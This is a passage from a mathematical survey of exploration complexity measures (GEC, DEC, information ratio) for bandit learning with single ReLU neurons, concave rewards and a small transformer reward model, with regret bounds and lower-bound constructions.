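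No such bound holds for the GEC. Its definition tests each candidate only on that candidate's own best response, so a large GEC implies nothing about algorithms that pair candidates with responses differently. The DEC takes a minimum over all distributions of responses, which covers the behaviour of every algorithm.

The "cheating code" problems mentioned by Foster and colleagues show how much this can matter. They contain auxiliary responses that reveal which problem the learner faces. One such problem builds on the earlier example, in which one response earns 1 and the rest earn 1/2. It has 2^25 of these ordinary responses, about 34 million, and 25 extra responses that encode the index of the best one in binary. The j-th extra response earns 1/4 if the j-th digit is 1, and nothing otherwise. An optimistic learner never tries an extra response, because an ordinary one earns more under every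 candidate. Posterior sampling never tries one either, because it plays the best response of whichever candidate it draws. Both have to search the ordinary responses one at a time, and even without noise they lose about 8 million in expectation. A learner that tries the extra responses first loses at most 25.

The GEC and the DEC reflect this difference. Each wrong candidate overestimates the reward of its own best response by 1/2 and agrees with the truth on the best responses of the other wrong candidates. The calculation for the positive neuron with a bias therefore applies again, and the GEC is at least T/64 until T reaches about 34 million. For the DEC, suppose the learner plays the reference's best response with probability 1 − q and a random extra response with probability q. Any other candidate differs from the reference in at least one digit, so the expected squared error is at least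 q/(25 · 16). With q = 200/γ, the credit for information is at least 1/2, which cancels the regret of playing the wrong ordinary response. The DEC is therefore at most 200/γ for references in the class.

Optimism can also be inefficient in reward classes without a planted code. *Two recent lower bounds for interactive decision making* (Han, 2023) gives the example of the reward ⟨θ, a⟩³ with θ of length 1, which is a single neuron with a cubic activation. The best achievable regret is of order min(T, d³ + d√T), but an optimistic learner makes no progress for about the first d⁴ rounds. For d = 200, d⁴ is 1.6 billion and d³ is 8 million.

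### The constrained DEC and the estimation gap

The upper and lower bounds of 2021 do not quite meet. The lower bound uses only nearby functions and references in F, while the upper bound uses the whole class and averages of its members. Only the upper bound contains the estimation error. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, removed all of these differences except the last. Their constrained DEC replaces the price on information with a hard limit:

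dec^c_ε(F) = max over f̂, min over p, max over f, of E_{a∼p} [ f(a_f) − f(a) ],

where f must lie within an expected squared Hellinger distance of ε² from f̂ under p. The references are averages of candidates, and the opponent may also pick f̂ itself.

Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret lies between T · dec^c_ε(F) at ε = 1/√T and the same expression at ε = √(Est/T). The lower bound now holds for expected regret and without the restriction to nearby functions, provided dec^c_ε(F) exceeds a constant multiple of ε. Upper bounds on the original DEC also give upper bounds on the constrained DEC, because dec^c_ε is at most dec_γ + γε² for every γ. For example, if the original DEC is at most D/γ, the constrained DEC is at most 2√D · ε. A bound on the constrained DEC may not give a comparable bound on the original, since the constrained DEC may be much smaller than the original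 suggests.

The upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret still differ by a factor of Est. Either bound can give the true rate, depending on the reward class. For linear rewards on the ball, the lower bound is of order √(dT) and the upper bound is of order d√T, which is the true rate. For A unrelated responses, the upper bound is √(AT log A), and the true rate is the lower bound, √(AT). Est is only about d log T for a single neuron, so the bounds can't differ by an exponential factor in any of the one-neuron classes.

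The lower bound also connects the DEC to the GEC, because it cannot exceed the regret of any learner. If an optimistic learner has regret of order β√(GT), the constrained DEC is at most of order β√G · ε. A polynomial GEC therefore implies a polynomial constrained DEC, but the cheating code shows that the DEC can be small when the GEC is large. Direct calculations for the two learnable classes give better bounds and simpler algorithms, although the GEC bounds already imply that their constrained DECs are polynomial.

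### The positive neuron with a bias

For ReLU rewards with a bias, Foster and colleagues prove that when d ≥ 16 there is a reference for which

dec_γ ≥ min( e^(d/8)/(24γ), 1/8 ),

even if the opponent may pick only nearby functions. A short calculation shows where the exponential comes from.

Let the reference be zero everywhere, and let the opponent draw θ uniformly from the unit sphere instead of choosing the worst case. This can only help the learner. The best response then earns 1/2. Whatever response a the learner tries, its reward is positive only if a lies within 60 degrees of θ, which happens with probability at most e^(−d/8). Outside that event the learner earns nothing and gets no information. Inside it, the learner earns at most 1/2 and gets credit for at most γ/4. The value of the game is therefore at least

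1/2 − e^(−d/8) · (1/2 + γ/4).

For d ≥ 16 and any γ up to e^(d/8), this is more than 1/8. With d = 200, for example, γ can be 70 billion and the learner's regret can still exceed γ times its squared error.

For larger γ, the opponent can shorten θ to length 1/2 + h. The best reward is then h, and the value is at least h − e^(−d/8) · (h + γh²). Choosing h = e^(d/8)/(2γ) makes this lower bound greater than e^(d/8)/(6γ). The argument uses squared error, but if scores are +1 or −1 with the given mean, the Hellinger distance is smaller than the squared error, so the bound also holds for the general DEC.

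Foster and colleagues then set γ = T in the lower bound on regret and show that every algorithm has regret of at least order min(e^(cd), T) on some function in this class, for some constant c > 0. Deliberate exploration does not help, because the class has no informative actions with low regret.

For fixed d, the DEC of this class falls towards zero as γ grows. The rewards are 1-Lipschitz, and the same paper gives a bound of order γ^(−1/(d+1)) for such functions. It also shows that, under mild conditions, sublinear regret is possible exactly when the DEC falls at least as fast as some power of 1/γ. The class is learnable by that criterion, but for d = 200 the exponent is 1/201, so γ would have to be 2^201 times as large to halve the bound.

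### The positive neuron without a bias

Trying both a and −a reveals ⟨θ, a⟩, so we can bound the DEC with an explicit mixture of the response that appears best and random coordinate directions. We calculate the bound below directly; it is not a published theorem.

Let e_1, …, e_d be the coordinate directions. For any reference f̂, let θ̄ be the vector whose j-th coordinate is f̂(e_j) − f̂(−e_j). If f̂ is a neuron, θ̄ is its weight vector, and if f̂ is an average of neurons, θ̄ is the average of their weight vectors. Let r be the length of θ̄, and let Δ be the distance from θ̄ to the opponent's choice θ.

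We first bound from below how much the learner discovers by exploring. The errors of f̂ at e_j and at −e_j differ by θ_j − θ̄_j, so their squares sum to at least (θ_j − θ̄_j)²/2. A response drawn uniformly from the 2d signed coordinate directions therefore has expected squared error of at least Δ²/(4d).

Such a response loses at most ‖θ‖, which is at most r + Δ. The greedy response θ̄/r loses much less when θ̄ is accurate, because

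r · ( ‖θ‖ − ⟨θ, θ̄/r⟩ ) = ½ [ Δ² − (‖θ‖ − r)² ] ≤ Δ²/2,

so its regret is at most Δ²/(2r). The regret is quadratic in Δ because the ball is round, and a small error in direction hardly lowers the reward.

If the learner explores with probability q and otherwise plays the greedy response, the value of the game is at most

Δ²/(2r) + q(r + Δ) − γqΔ²/(4d).

Suppose first that r ≥ 4d/γ, and set q = 4d/(γr). The information credit is then Δ²/r, twice the greedy regret, and the expression becomes 4d/γ + qΔ − Δ²/(2r). Its maximum over Δ is 4d/γ + q²r/2, which is at most 6d/γ. If r < 4d/γ, the reference predicts so little reward that the learner loses little by exploring all the time. With q = 1, the value is at most r + Δ − γΔ²/(4d), which is below 5d/γ. Hence

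dec_γ ≤ 6d/γ

for every reference, whether or not it belongs to the class.

This is the same order as for linear rewards. The regret is at most 2√(6d · T · Est), or about d√T up to logarithmic factors, compared with the d²√T that the GEC gave for the optimistic learner. The algorithm is also simple. It fits the scores, usually plays the action that looks best, and sometimes tries a random signed coordinate direction. For d = 200, T = 10⁸, a reference of length 1 and an estimation error of d log T, it explores in about one round in seven.

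The bound depends on the shape of the response set. On a symmetric set with corners, such as the convex hull of the signed coordinate directions, the greedy response can have regret proportional to Δ. If we bound this regret by 2Δ, the same mixture gives a DEC of at most 4√(d/γ) and regret of order (d · Est)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which is worse in T but still polynomial in d. If every response shares a constant feature, a and −a are never both available, so the calculation fails just as the GEC bound did.

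### The negative neuron

The negative neuron is a concave function of the response, and concavity alone is enough to make the DEC polynomial in d. Foster and colleagues adapt an earlier result by Lattimore to show that for concave 1-Lipschitz rewards between 0 and 1, the DEC is at most of order d⁴/γ, up to logarithmic factors. This gives a regret bound of order d^2.5 · √T. For d = 200, ignoring constants, the regret bound becomes informative only after about 3 × 10¹¹ rounds, not much sooner than the eluder bound does.

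Research on convex bandits, where the learner minimizes an unknown convex loss, has since improved the rate. For a fixed loss observed with noise, the best upper bound is of order d^1.5 · √T. *Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimization with d^(3/2)√n Regret* (Bakhtiari, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) proves the same rate when an adversary changes the loss in every round, improving on the previous best of d^2.5 · √T.

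Until July 2026, the best known lower bound was the d√T of linear rewards. Rajaraman (2026) then proved a lower bound of order d^(5/4) · √T in *The Price of Hidden Curvature*. A revised version by Rajaraman and Han improves this to d^(4/3) · √T once T exceeds order d^(10/3). Up to logarithmic factors, the upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of d^(1/6), or about 2.4 when d = 200. Rajaraman conjectures that the upper bound is tight.

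The hard functions in this lower bound split each response into halves, a¹ and a². The learner has to find a hidden target for a¹, but scores give almost no information about the target unless a² is close to an unknown linear function of a¹. So the learner must first spend rounds learning that function, or guess, to get useful scores. General concave rewards are therefore harder than linear ones, and no argument that uses only concavity can prove a rate of d√T for the negative neuron.

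The negative neuron has more structure than that, because its shape is known. Han lists known concave functions of ⟨θ, a⟩ among the problems with the same optimal rate as linear rewards. The DEC of the negative neuron is also of the same order as the linear DEC, which follows from a variant of the calculation for the positive neuron without a bias. For any response a with norm at most 1/4, ⟨θ, a⟩ + 1/4 is nonnegative, so every candidate's neuron is active and the reward is exactly 0.8 − 0.8⟨θ, a⟩. The learner can therefore explore with the responses ±e_j/4 as if the problem were linear.

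Let θ̄ now have coordinates 2.5 · [f̂(−e_j/4) − f̂(e_j/4)], with r and Δ as before. The exploratory responses have an expected squared error of at least Δ²/(25d) and an average regret of at most 0.8‖θ‖. The greedy response is −θ̄/r, with regret of at most 0.4Δ²/r. Exploring with probability q = 20d/(γr), or always if this exceeds 1, gives

dec_γ ≤ 24d/γ.

E2D therefore has regret of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, the same order as the optimistic learner's. Unlike the optimistic bound, this calculation relies on short responses, so it fails if an embedding scales every response to length 1.

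### A small eluder dimension implies a small DEC, but not the reverse

Existing results for the eluder dimension are not lost if we move to the DEC. Foster and colleagues prove that, up to a constant and for γ ≥ e,

dec_γ(F) ≤ min over ε > 0 of { ε + Edim(F, ε) · log²γ/γ },

which recovers the usual regret bound of order √(Edim · T), apart from logarithmic and estimation factors. A second version of the theorem replaces the eluder dimension with the square of the star number. To define the star number, we again take a list of responses on each of which some candidate errs by more than ε. This time the candidate's squared errors on all the other responses in the list, and not only the earlier ones, must add up to at most ε². The condition is stricter, so the star number is never larger than the eluder dimension, and for some classes it is far smaller.

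In each eluder sequence for the one-neuron classes, every candidate agrees with the truth on all responses except its own, so the star number is exponential in d for all three classes. For d = 200 it is at least about 6 × 10¹⁰, yet the DEC is at most 1,200/γ for the positive neuron without a bias and 4,800/γ for the negative neuron. A small DEC therefore does not imply a small star number, and Foster and colleagues point out the same for concave rewards in general.

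## The information ratio of posterior sampling on ReLU rewards

In every round, E2D has to find a distribution over responses that works against any opponent. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids this step. The learner starts with a prior distribution over F and updates it to a posterior after each score. In each round it draws one candidate from the posterior and gives the response that is best under that candidate. It therefore picks each response with its posterior probability of being the best.

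### Definition and regret bound

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, compare the regret in each round with the information the learner gains about the best response. They treat f⋆ as a draw from the learner's prior and average regret over that draw to get the Bayesian regret.

The best response A⋆ is then random too. Its entropy, H(A⋆) = −Σ P(A⋆ = a) log P(A⋆ = a), is zero if the learner knows the best response and log N if N responses are equally likely to be best. The information gain I_t of round t is the expected drop in this entropy when the learner sees the score for a_t. The information ratio is

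Γ_t = ( E_t[ f⋆(A⋆) − f⋆(a_t) ] )² / I_t,

where E_t averages over the posterior at the start of the round. A small ratio means that a round can be costly only if it is also informative.

If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the expected regret of round t is at most √(Γ · I_t). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E[Reg(T)] ≤ √( Γ · T · E[Σ_t I_t] ) ≤ √( Γ · H(A⋆) · T ).

The second inequality holds because the learner cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with. The bound has the same form as the earlier ones, with Γ as the measure of exploration and H(A⋆) in place of log|F|. When the set of responses is a ball, H(A⋆) can be infinite, but rounding A⋆ to a grid of spacing about 1/T reduces the entropy to order d log T and adds little regret.

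For linear rewards with scores between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most d/2. To see why, let a_1, …, a_N be the possible best responses and p_i the posterior probability of a_i. Consider the matrix with entries

M_ij = √(p_i p_j) · ( E[f⋆(a_j) | A⋆ = a_i] − E[f⋆(a_j)] ).

The matrix's diagonal entries sum to the expected regret of posterior sampling. Its squared entries sum to at most half the information gain, by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two means by the divergence between their distributions. The squared trace of a matrix is at most its rank times the sum of its squared entries, so the information ratio is at most half the rank. With linear rewards, each entry is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, so the rank is at most d and the ratio at most d/2. For A unrelated responses, the same argument bounds the ratio by A/2. With a ReLU, the rank can be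 as large as the number of candidates, so this proof gives no useful bound for neurons.

### The positive neuron with a bias

Suppose the N ≥ e^(d/8) candidates from the eluder sequence of the positive neuron with a bias have equal prior probability, and scores have Gaussian noise of variance 1. In the first round, posterior sampling picks the right response with probability 1/N, so its expected regret is (1 − 1/N)/2.

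Posterior sampling also gains almost no information. The response it tries has reward 1/2 with probability 1/N and 0 otherwise. The information gain is at most the average divergence between the score's distribution and pure noise, which is (1/N) · (1/2)²/2 = 1/(8N). The information ratio is therefore at least 2N(1 − 1/N)², or about 2N. For d = 200 this is more than 10¹¹, and the regret bound exceeds T for over three trillion rounds.

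A large ratio for posterior sampling might only mean that posterior sampling is a poor choice. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) proposes information-directed sampling, which picks the distribution over responses with the smallest ratio in each round. This ratio is never above that of posterior sampling, so the same regret bound applies. Information-directed sampling can try a response that is certainly not the best if its score provides enough information about the others. In the cheating-code problem without noise, for example, a coded response has a ratio of about 1.1, compared with about 460,000 for posterior sampling. The method can also collect information that becomes useful only in combination with later scores, and it ignores information that has no bearing on the best response.

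None of this helps with the positive neuron with a bias, since every algorithm fails on it, as we saw from the DEC. Under a uniform prior over all directions of θ, any response has an information gain of at most e^(−d/8)/8 and an expected regret close to 1/2. Every rule therefore has an information ratio of at least about 2e^(d/8).

### The negative neuron

Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Bandit Convex Optimisation*, analysed posterior sampling for minimizing an unknown convex loss. They proved a Bayesian regret bound of order d^2.5 · √T, up to logarithmic factors, for losses that are a convex and monotone function of one projection ⟨θ, a⟩. The bound holds even if the learner knows neither the direction θ nor the shape of the function.

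The negative neuron belongs to this class because one minus its reward is convex and non-decreasing in ⟨θ, a⟩. Its slope is at most 0.8, so it also meets the 1-Lipschitz requirement on losses. The theorem assumes that each observation is 0 or 1, but a learner with scores between 0 and 1 can randomly round each one to 0 or 1 without changing its mean. The entropy contributes a factor of about √d to the regret bound, so the rest corresponds to an information ratio of order d⁴.

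Li's bound of order d^4.5 · √T also covers losses that are not monotone. Li explains the polynomial dependence on d by counting losses whose minimizers reveal almost nothing about one another. A positive neuron with a bias allows exponentially many such functions, but convex functions of one projection allow at most 3(d + 1)² − (d + 1) − 1, which is 121,001 when d = 200. If a loss with direction θ barely changes what the learner expects to see at the other losses' minimizers, convexity forces the projections of those minimizers onto θ into two thin bands, one on each side of the loss's own minimizer. Only order d² losses can meet this condition at once.

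Every response with ⟨θ, a⟩ ≤ −1/4 earns the negative neuron's maximum reward, so a drawn candidate often has many tied best responses. Li's theorem holds for any tie-breaking rule that the learner fixes in advance, but not for one that depends on the scores. The theorem's constants are so large that, at d = 200, its explicit bound falls below T only after about 6 × 10³⁴ rounds, far later than the eluder bound does.

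Much of this difficulty comes from not knowing the shape of the function. Bakhtiari and colleagues also asked about the ratio when the shape is known, which Li does not address. For the negative neuron, the GEC gives a bound of order d up to logarithmic factors. This bound comes from a direct calculation, not a published theorem.

Suppose that θ has length 1, so that the best response determines the reward function. Draw candidates f_1, …, f_n and f′ independently from the current posterior, and apply the inequality that defines the GEC to the sequence f_1, …, f_n, with f′ in place of the true reward function f⋆. Let Δ be the expected regret of posterior sampling in the current round, and let V be the posterior variance of the reward, averaged over the responses that posterior sampling might pick.

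In expectation, each term on the left of the inequality is Δ, because f_t and f′ are independent draws from the same posterior. Each squared error in the double sum has expectation 2V, and there are n(n − 1)/2 of them. Dividing by n gives

Δ ≤ √(G · V) + 2√(G/n) + ε.

The draws are imaginary, so n can be arbitrarily large. With n = T² and ε = 1/T, the last two terms add at most 2√G + 1 to the regret over all T rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, the information gain is at least 2V for scores between 0 and 1. The information ratio is therefore at most G/2, apart from the additive terms.

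The GEC of the negative neuron is of order d up to logarithmic factors, and G grows only logarithmically with n, so the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. The optimistic learner and E2D have regret of the same order. If the length of θ is unknown, the argument still works when information about the best response is replaced by information about θ.

### Concave rewards on which posterior sampling fails

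The DEC is polynomial for every class of bounded, Lipschitz concave rewards, but posterior sampling needs more structure than concavity. Bakhtiari and colleagues show that posterior sampling has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for any convex loss in one dimension, but can fail catastrophically in high dimensions.

An example shows how this can happen. Take the unit vectors v_1, …, v_N from before, with pairwise inner products at most 1/2, and let candidate i have the loss

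ℓ_i(a) = max{ 3/4 − ⟨v_i, a⟩/8, max over j ≠ i of ⟨v_j, a⟩ }.

This loss is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Its only minimizer is v_i, where it equals 5/8, and it equals 1 at every other v_j. Suppose the prior is uniform and there is no noise. Posterior sampling tries one of the v_j, almost always observes a loss of 1, and rules out a single candidate. For d = 200, its expected regret is more than 13 billion.

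A learner can find the answer much faster by trying short responses. At the response e_k/2, where e_k is a coordinate direction, the loss of candidate i is 3/4 minus one sixteenth of the k-th coordinate of v_i. A learner that tries all 200 of these responses knows v_i exactly and loses at most 38 in total. Posterior sampling never tries them because no candidate's loss is minimized at any of them.

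So for convex losses the smallest possible ratio can be far below the ratio of posterior sampling. *Improved Regret for Zeroth-Order Adversarial Bandit Convex Optimisation* (Lattimore, 2020) used a better exploratory distribution to prove an information-theoretic bound of order d^2.5 · √T for all bounded convex losses. Bakhtiari and colleagues also found that, in the general convex case, the standard information-theoretic argument cannot give a better rate than d^1.5 · √T, which is already the best known upper bound.

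### The positive neuron without a bias

The theorems on convex losses don't apply to the positive neuron without a bias, because 1 − relu(⟨θ, a⟩) is concave. The calculation based on the GEC still gives an information ratio of at most order d³ and Bayesian regret of at most order d²√T, up to logarithmic factors. Like the GEC bound, this calculation requires the responses to fill the ball.

The true ratio may be much smaller. With a uniform prior over directions and Gaussian noise of variance 1, the first-round regret is close to 1. The projection ⟨θ, a⟩ is typically about 1/√d in size, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged half of the time. The reward variance is then about 0.34/d and the information gain about half that, so the ratio is about 6d, or roughly 1,100 when d = 200. This estimate covers only the first round, and the ratio could be higher under a later posterior.

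The closest problem studied in detail is bandit phase retrieval, where the reward is ⟨θ, a⟩². *Bandit Phase Retrieval* (Lattimore and Hao, 2021) assumes that θ has a known length r. Under a uniform prior, the first response incurs regret of about r² and yields information of about r⁴/d², because squaring a small projection makes it smaller still. The information ratio is therefore of order d², about 40,000 when d = 200, and the general bound gives regret of order d^1.5 · √T. Other researchers had conjectured that this rate was optimal for a wider family of problems, but Lattimore and Hao proved that the best achievable regret for phase retrieval is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

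The general bound is loose because it applies the worst ratio to every round, while a careful learner gains information faster over time. Suppose the learner has already found a direction u that correlates with θ and is testing an orthogonal direction v. It can compare the responses (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, whose rewards differ by 2⟨u, θ⟩⟨v, θ⟩. This difference is easier to detect when u correlates more strongly with θ. Lattimore and Hao's algorithm builds up a good direction this way, explores around it, and then commits to its best estimate.

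It is unclear whether simpler methods can achieve the same rate. Lattimore and Hao were unable to prove it for optimism, posterior sampling or information-directed sampling. A uniform bound on the ratio can therefore show that regret is polynomial in d without giving the right power of d. The d³ bound for the positive neuron may also have the wrong power, although the ReLU doesn't have the weak initial signal that causes the problem in phase retrieval.

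### From a worst-case opponent to a prior

The information ratio and the DEC are closely related. Suppose we reverse the order of play in the game that defines the DEC, so that the opponent first commits to a prior μ over F and the learner picks its distribution knowing μ. The value becomes

max over μ, min over p, of E_{f∼μ, a∼p} [ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ · (f(a) − f̂(a))² ].

Foster and colleagues show that under mild conditions this Bayesian DEC equals the original. We can therefore bound the DEC by finding a good distribution for each prior separately. Foster and Rakhlin use posterior sampling in this way to recover a DEC of order A/γ for A unrelated responses.

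An information ratio bound gives a DEC bound in much the same way. Suppose that for every prior some rule has a ratio of at most Γ, and that scores have Gaussian noise of variance 1. The information gain is then at most V/2, where V is now the variance of the reward under μ at the responses the rule tries. The regret is at most

√(Γ · V/2) ≤ Γ/(8γ) + γV.

The mean of f(a) under μ minimizes the expected squared error, so V is at most the expected squared error of f̂. Subtracting the information term gives dec_γ ≤ Γ/(8γ). This holds whether the rule is information-directed sampling, posterior sampling or anything else. A small ratio for posterior sampling is therefore sufficient for a small DEC, but the convex example shows that it is not necessary.

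*On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2022) proves a near-equivalence between a version of the information ratio and the DEC for problems in which the reward function can change every round. This version subtracts γ times the information gain from the regret instead of dividing by the information gain. Its prior covers pairs of a reward function and a comparison response, which need not be the best response for that function. Up to a factor of 4 in γ, this quantity equals the DEC of the convex hull of the class, which contains all mixtures of the class's members.

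Taking the convex hull makes little difference for the negative neuron, because mixtures of concave functions are concave and the general bound of order d⁴/γ still applies. The hull of the positive neurons without a bias contains averages of arbitrarily many neurons. The earlier bound of 6d/γ doesn't extend to this setting, because it allowed such averages as references but not as the opponent's choice, so this version of the ratio could greatly exaggerate the difficulty of problems with a fixed reward function. In reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, for instance, the DEC is polynomial, but the DEC of the convex hull is exponential.

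Bayesian bounds can also lead to algorithms that need no prior. Earlier work showed that a good algorithm exists, without identifying it, by using the fact that the best worst-case regret equals the Bayesian regret under the hardest prior. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* (Lattimore and György, 2020) constructs one. If some rule has a small information ratio for every prior, this algorithm achieves the same regret bound against an adversary. In each round, it solves a convex optimization problem, which may be infinite-dimensional, to choose an exploratory distribution and a loss estimator. The guarantee doesn't extend to posterior sampling.

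### Worst-case guarantees and feel-good sampling

A bound on Bayesian regret permits very high regret on reward functions with low prior probability. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two responses and a uniform prior over N candidate reward functions. Every candidate assigns response 1 a reward of 0.5. The true function assigns response 2 a reward of 1, while the other candidates assign it at most 0.4.

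Posterior sampling tries response 2 only if it draws the true function, which happens with probability 1/N. Otherwise it tries response 1, and the posterior doesn't change because every candidate function gives that response the same reward. The regret after T rounds is at least 0.5 · T · (1 − 1/N)^T. With a million candidates and a million rounds, this bound is about 184,000.

The information ratio is at most 1 because there are only two responses. The entropy of the best response is tiny because the prior gives response 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being best. The Bayesian regret bound for a million rounds is therefore about 4. This bound is correct, but it gives the case where response 2 is best a weight of only one in a million, and a developer with a single true reward function may be in that case.

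Zhang's remedy is feel-good Thompson sampling. The GEC bound for posterior sampling takes its extra weight on high predictions from this method. In every round, the learner adds λ times a candidate's highest predicted reward, capped at a constant, to the logarithm of that candidate's weight. In the example, the true function gains λ/2 per round over its rivals. With λ = 1/√T, it overcomes a prior disadvantage of a million to one after about 2√T · log N rounds, or 28,000, and regret falls to at most about 14,000. In general, for A responses and N candidates, Zhang proves worst-case regret of order √(AT log N), which matches the known lower bound. However, the extra term can leave the posterior without a closed form, so that the learner has to sample from it approximately.

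The problem also arises outside artificial reward classes. In *On the Suboptimality of Thompson Sampling in High Dimensions*, Zhang and Combes study problems in which the learner picks a combination of items and sees a score for each item in it. They find that the regret of posterior sampling can grow exponentially with the dimension, even when rewards are linear and the prior is uniform.

For single neurons on the full ball, symmetry can make the worst-case expected regret equal the average. Suppose that θ has length 1, its direction has a uniform prior, and the learner breaks ties by choosing the sampled θ or its negative. Rotating the true θ then rotates the learner's choices in the same way, so the expected regret is the same for every direction. The Bayesian bounds for the negative neuron and the positive neuron without a bias therefore hold for every θ of length 1. Embeddings of real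 responses don't fill a ball evenly, so they lack this symmetry, and a worst-case guarantee needs something like the feel-good term.

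## Multi-layer networks and transformer reward models

The reward models that developers train have many layers. The upper bounds for single neurons do not carry over to them, but the lower bounds do, because a class of networks that contains the positive neuron with a bias is at least as hard to explore as that neuron by any of the three measures.

### Larger classes are never easier

Suppose that F′ is a subclass of F, and that both assign rewards to the same set of responses. Zhong and colleagues define the GEC for one fixed true function, so here we take its largest value over all true functions in the class. For any true function in F′, every sequence of candidates from F′ is also a sequence from F, so any G that satisfies the defining inequality for F also satisfies it for F′. The GEC of F is therefore at least as large as that of F′.

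The DEC of F is at least that of any subclass F′. For a fixed reference and distribution p, the worst case over F is at least as bad for the learner as the worst case over F′. This remains true after the learner chooses the best p for each class, and every reference allowed for F′ is also allowed for F.

A prior on F′ is also a prior on F that gives the other functions no weight, so the largest information ratio over all priors cannot fall when the class grows. But a particular prior that spreads its weight over F may still have a small ratio. Moreover, regret depends on the average ratio rather than the largest one, as *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) points out.

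The responses have to stay the same because adding responses can make a problem easier, as the cheating code did, and removing them can make it harder, as the constant feature did for the positive neuron without a bias.

The class of one-hidden-layer networks with biases contains the positive neuron with a bias. Classes of deeper networks contain it too, because relu(relu(z)) = relu(z), so further layers can pass the neuron's output on unchanged. The exponential lower bounds therefore hold for all of these classes.

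Other activations do not help much. A leaky ReLU returns z for positive inputs and αz for negative ones, with α between 0 and 1. Its slope never falls below α, so a single leaky neuron has an eluder dimension of about d/α², up to logarithmic factors. Dong and colleagues observe that a few leaky neurons can imitate an ordinary ReLU, and two are enough:

relu(z) = [ leaky(z) + α · leaky(−z) ] / (1 − α²).

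Adding a second neuron thus turns a class with a polynomial eluder dimension into one that no algorithm can explore efficiently.

Many transformers use smooth activations such as GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose we feed 4√d · (⟨θ, a⟩ − 1/2) into one GELU neuron and divide its output by 4√d. The reward at a = θ is close to 1/2. But for any fixed response, all but a fraction e^(−0.08d) of directions θ give a reward smaller than e^(−0.08d) in absolute value, so trying that response reveals almost nothing about θ. The exponent 0.08d is smaller than the d/8 for ReLU, and the input weight vector must have norm of order √d (here 4√d, or about 57 when d = 200).

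Removing the biases avoids the exponential difficulty only in shallow networks, and the difficulty returns with two hidden layers. The average of |⟨u, a⟩| over random unit vectors u is proportional to the length of a, so a first layer of order d neurons can estimate that length to within 10% for all responses simultaneously. A second layer can then compute approximately relu(⟨θ, a⟩ − ‖a‖/2), which is zero unless a is within about 60 degrees of θ.

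### A hidden-string reward for transformers

The inputs to a transformer reward model are strings of tokens, which form a discrete set rather than a full ball. The following example shows that the same difficulty still arises. It is a direct construction, not a published theorem.

Let each response s consist of d tokens, each equal to +1 or −1, and let h be a hidden string of the same kind. If s agrees with h in m positions, its reward is relu(2m/d − 3/2). The reward is zero unless the strings agree in more than three quarters of their positions, and it is 1/2 when s = h.

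Let a = s/√d and θ = h/√d. Both vectors have length 1, and ⟨θ, a⟩ = 2m/d − 1, so the reward equals relu(⟨θ, a⟩ − 1/2). This is the single positive neuron with a bias, where the responses and weights are restricted to the corners of a cube.

Having fewer responses can change the difficulty, so we have to check the probabilities again. A uniformly random string agrees with h in each position independently with probability 1/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of agreements m exceeds 3d/4 with probability at most e^(−d/8). The same bound holds for any fixed response when the hidden string is random.

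Until the learner earns a positive reward, its scores are the same noise whatever h is. With a random hidden string, any strategy therefore finds a positive reward within T rounds with probability at most T · e^(−d/8), and its expected regret is at least

(T/2) · (1 − T · e^(−d/8)).

With d = 200 and a billion rounds, the learner has a more than 98% chance of never seeing a positive reward, and it loses at least 493 million of a possible 500 million.

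The earlier calculations for the three measures also apply here. Greedy selection finds at least e^(d/8) strings, no two of which agree in more than three quarters of their positions, and these make the GEC at least T/64 for T up to e^(d/8). A uniform prior over hidden strings makes the DEC and the information ratio exponential. Estimation is easy by comparison, because there are only 2^d candidates, so log|F| is only 139 when d = 200.

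A small transformer can compute this reward. It needs two blocks, one attention head, and a vector of width 5 at each position. The vector at position j initially contains the token s_j, a learned position embedding equal to h_j, and three zeros.

1. The first block's attention adds nothing. Its ReLU layer computes relu(s_j + h_j − 1) + relu(−s_j − h_j − 1), which is 1 if the token matches the hidden string and 0 otherwise, and writes the result into the third coordinate.
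2. The second block's attention has query and key weights of zero, so it gives every position the same weight, 1/d. At the last position it collects the average of the matches, m/d, in the fourth coordinate.
3. The second ReLU layer computes relu(2 · (m/d) − 3/2) and writes it into the fifth coordinate, which a linear output layer reads as the reward.

No weight, bias or embedding exceeds 2 in absolute value, and each ReLU layer needs at most two neurons. The position embeddings store the d unknown bits. If the position embeddings are fixed instead, with one coordinate per position, the first layer's weights store the bits and the width grows to d + 4.

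The sketch leaves out layer normalization, which shifts each vector to mean zero and rescales it. We can handle this by pairing every coordinate with its negative and taking the constants 1 and 3/2 from a constant coordinate. Normalization then changes the size of the positive rewards, but the same strings still have zero reward.

The example depends on positional information. Without it, and with every token attending to the whole string, the reward can depend only on how many tokens equal +1. The d + 1 possible counts then behave like d + 1 separate responses, so the DEC is at most of order d/γ. This bound weakens quickly as the vocabulary grows, because with V kinds of token the number of possible combinations of counts is of order d^(V−1).

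### Guarantees for local maxima

Dong and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for finding a near-optimal response in the ball. For one ReLU neuron whose bias may depend on the target accuracy ε, every algorithm needs at least order ε^(−(d−2)) rounds in the worst case, even if the scores have no noise. They therefore aim for a local maximum instead of a global one.

Here, a response is an approximate local maximum if the reward's gradient there has length at most ε and its second derivative in any direction is at most a constant times √ε. Local regret compares the learner's rewards with the reward of the worst such response, rather than that of the best response overall.

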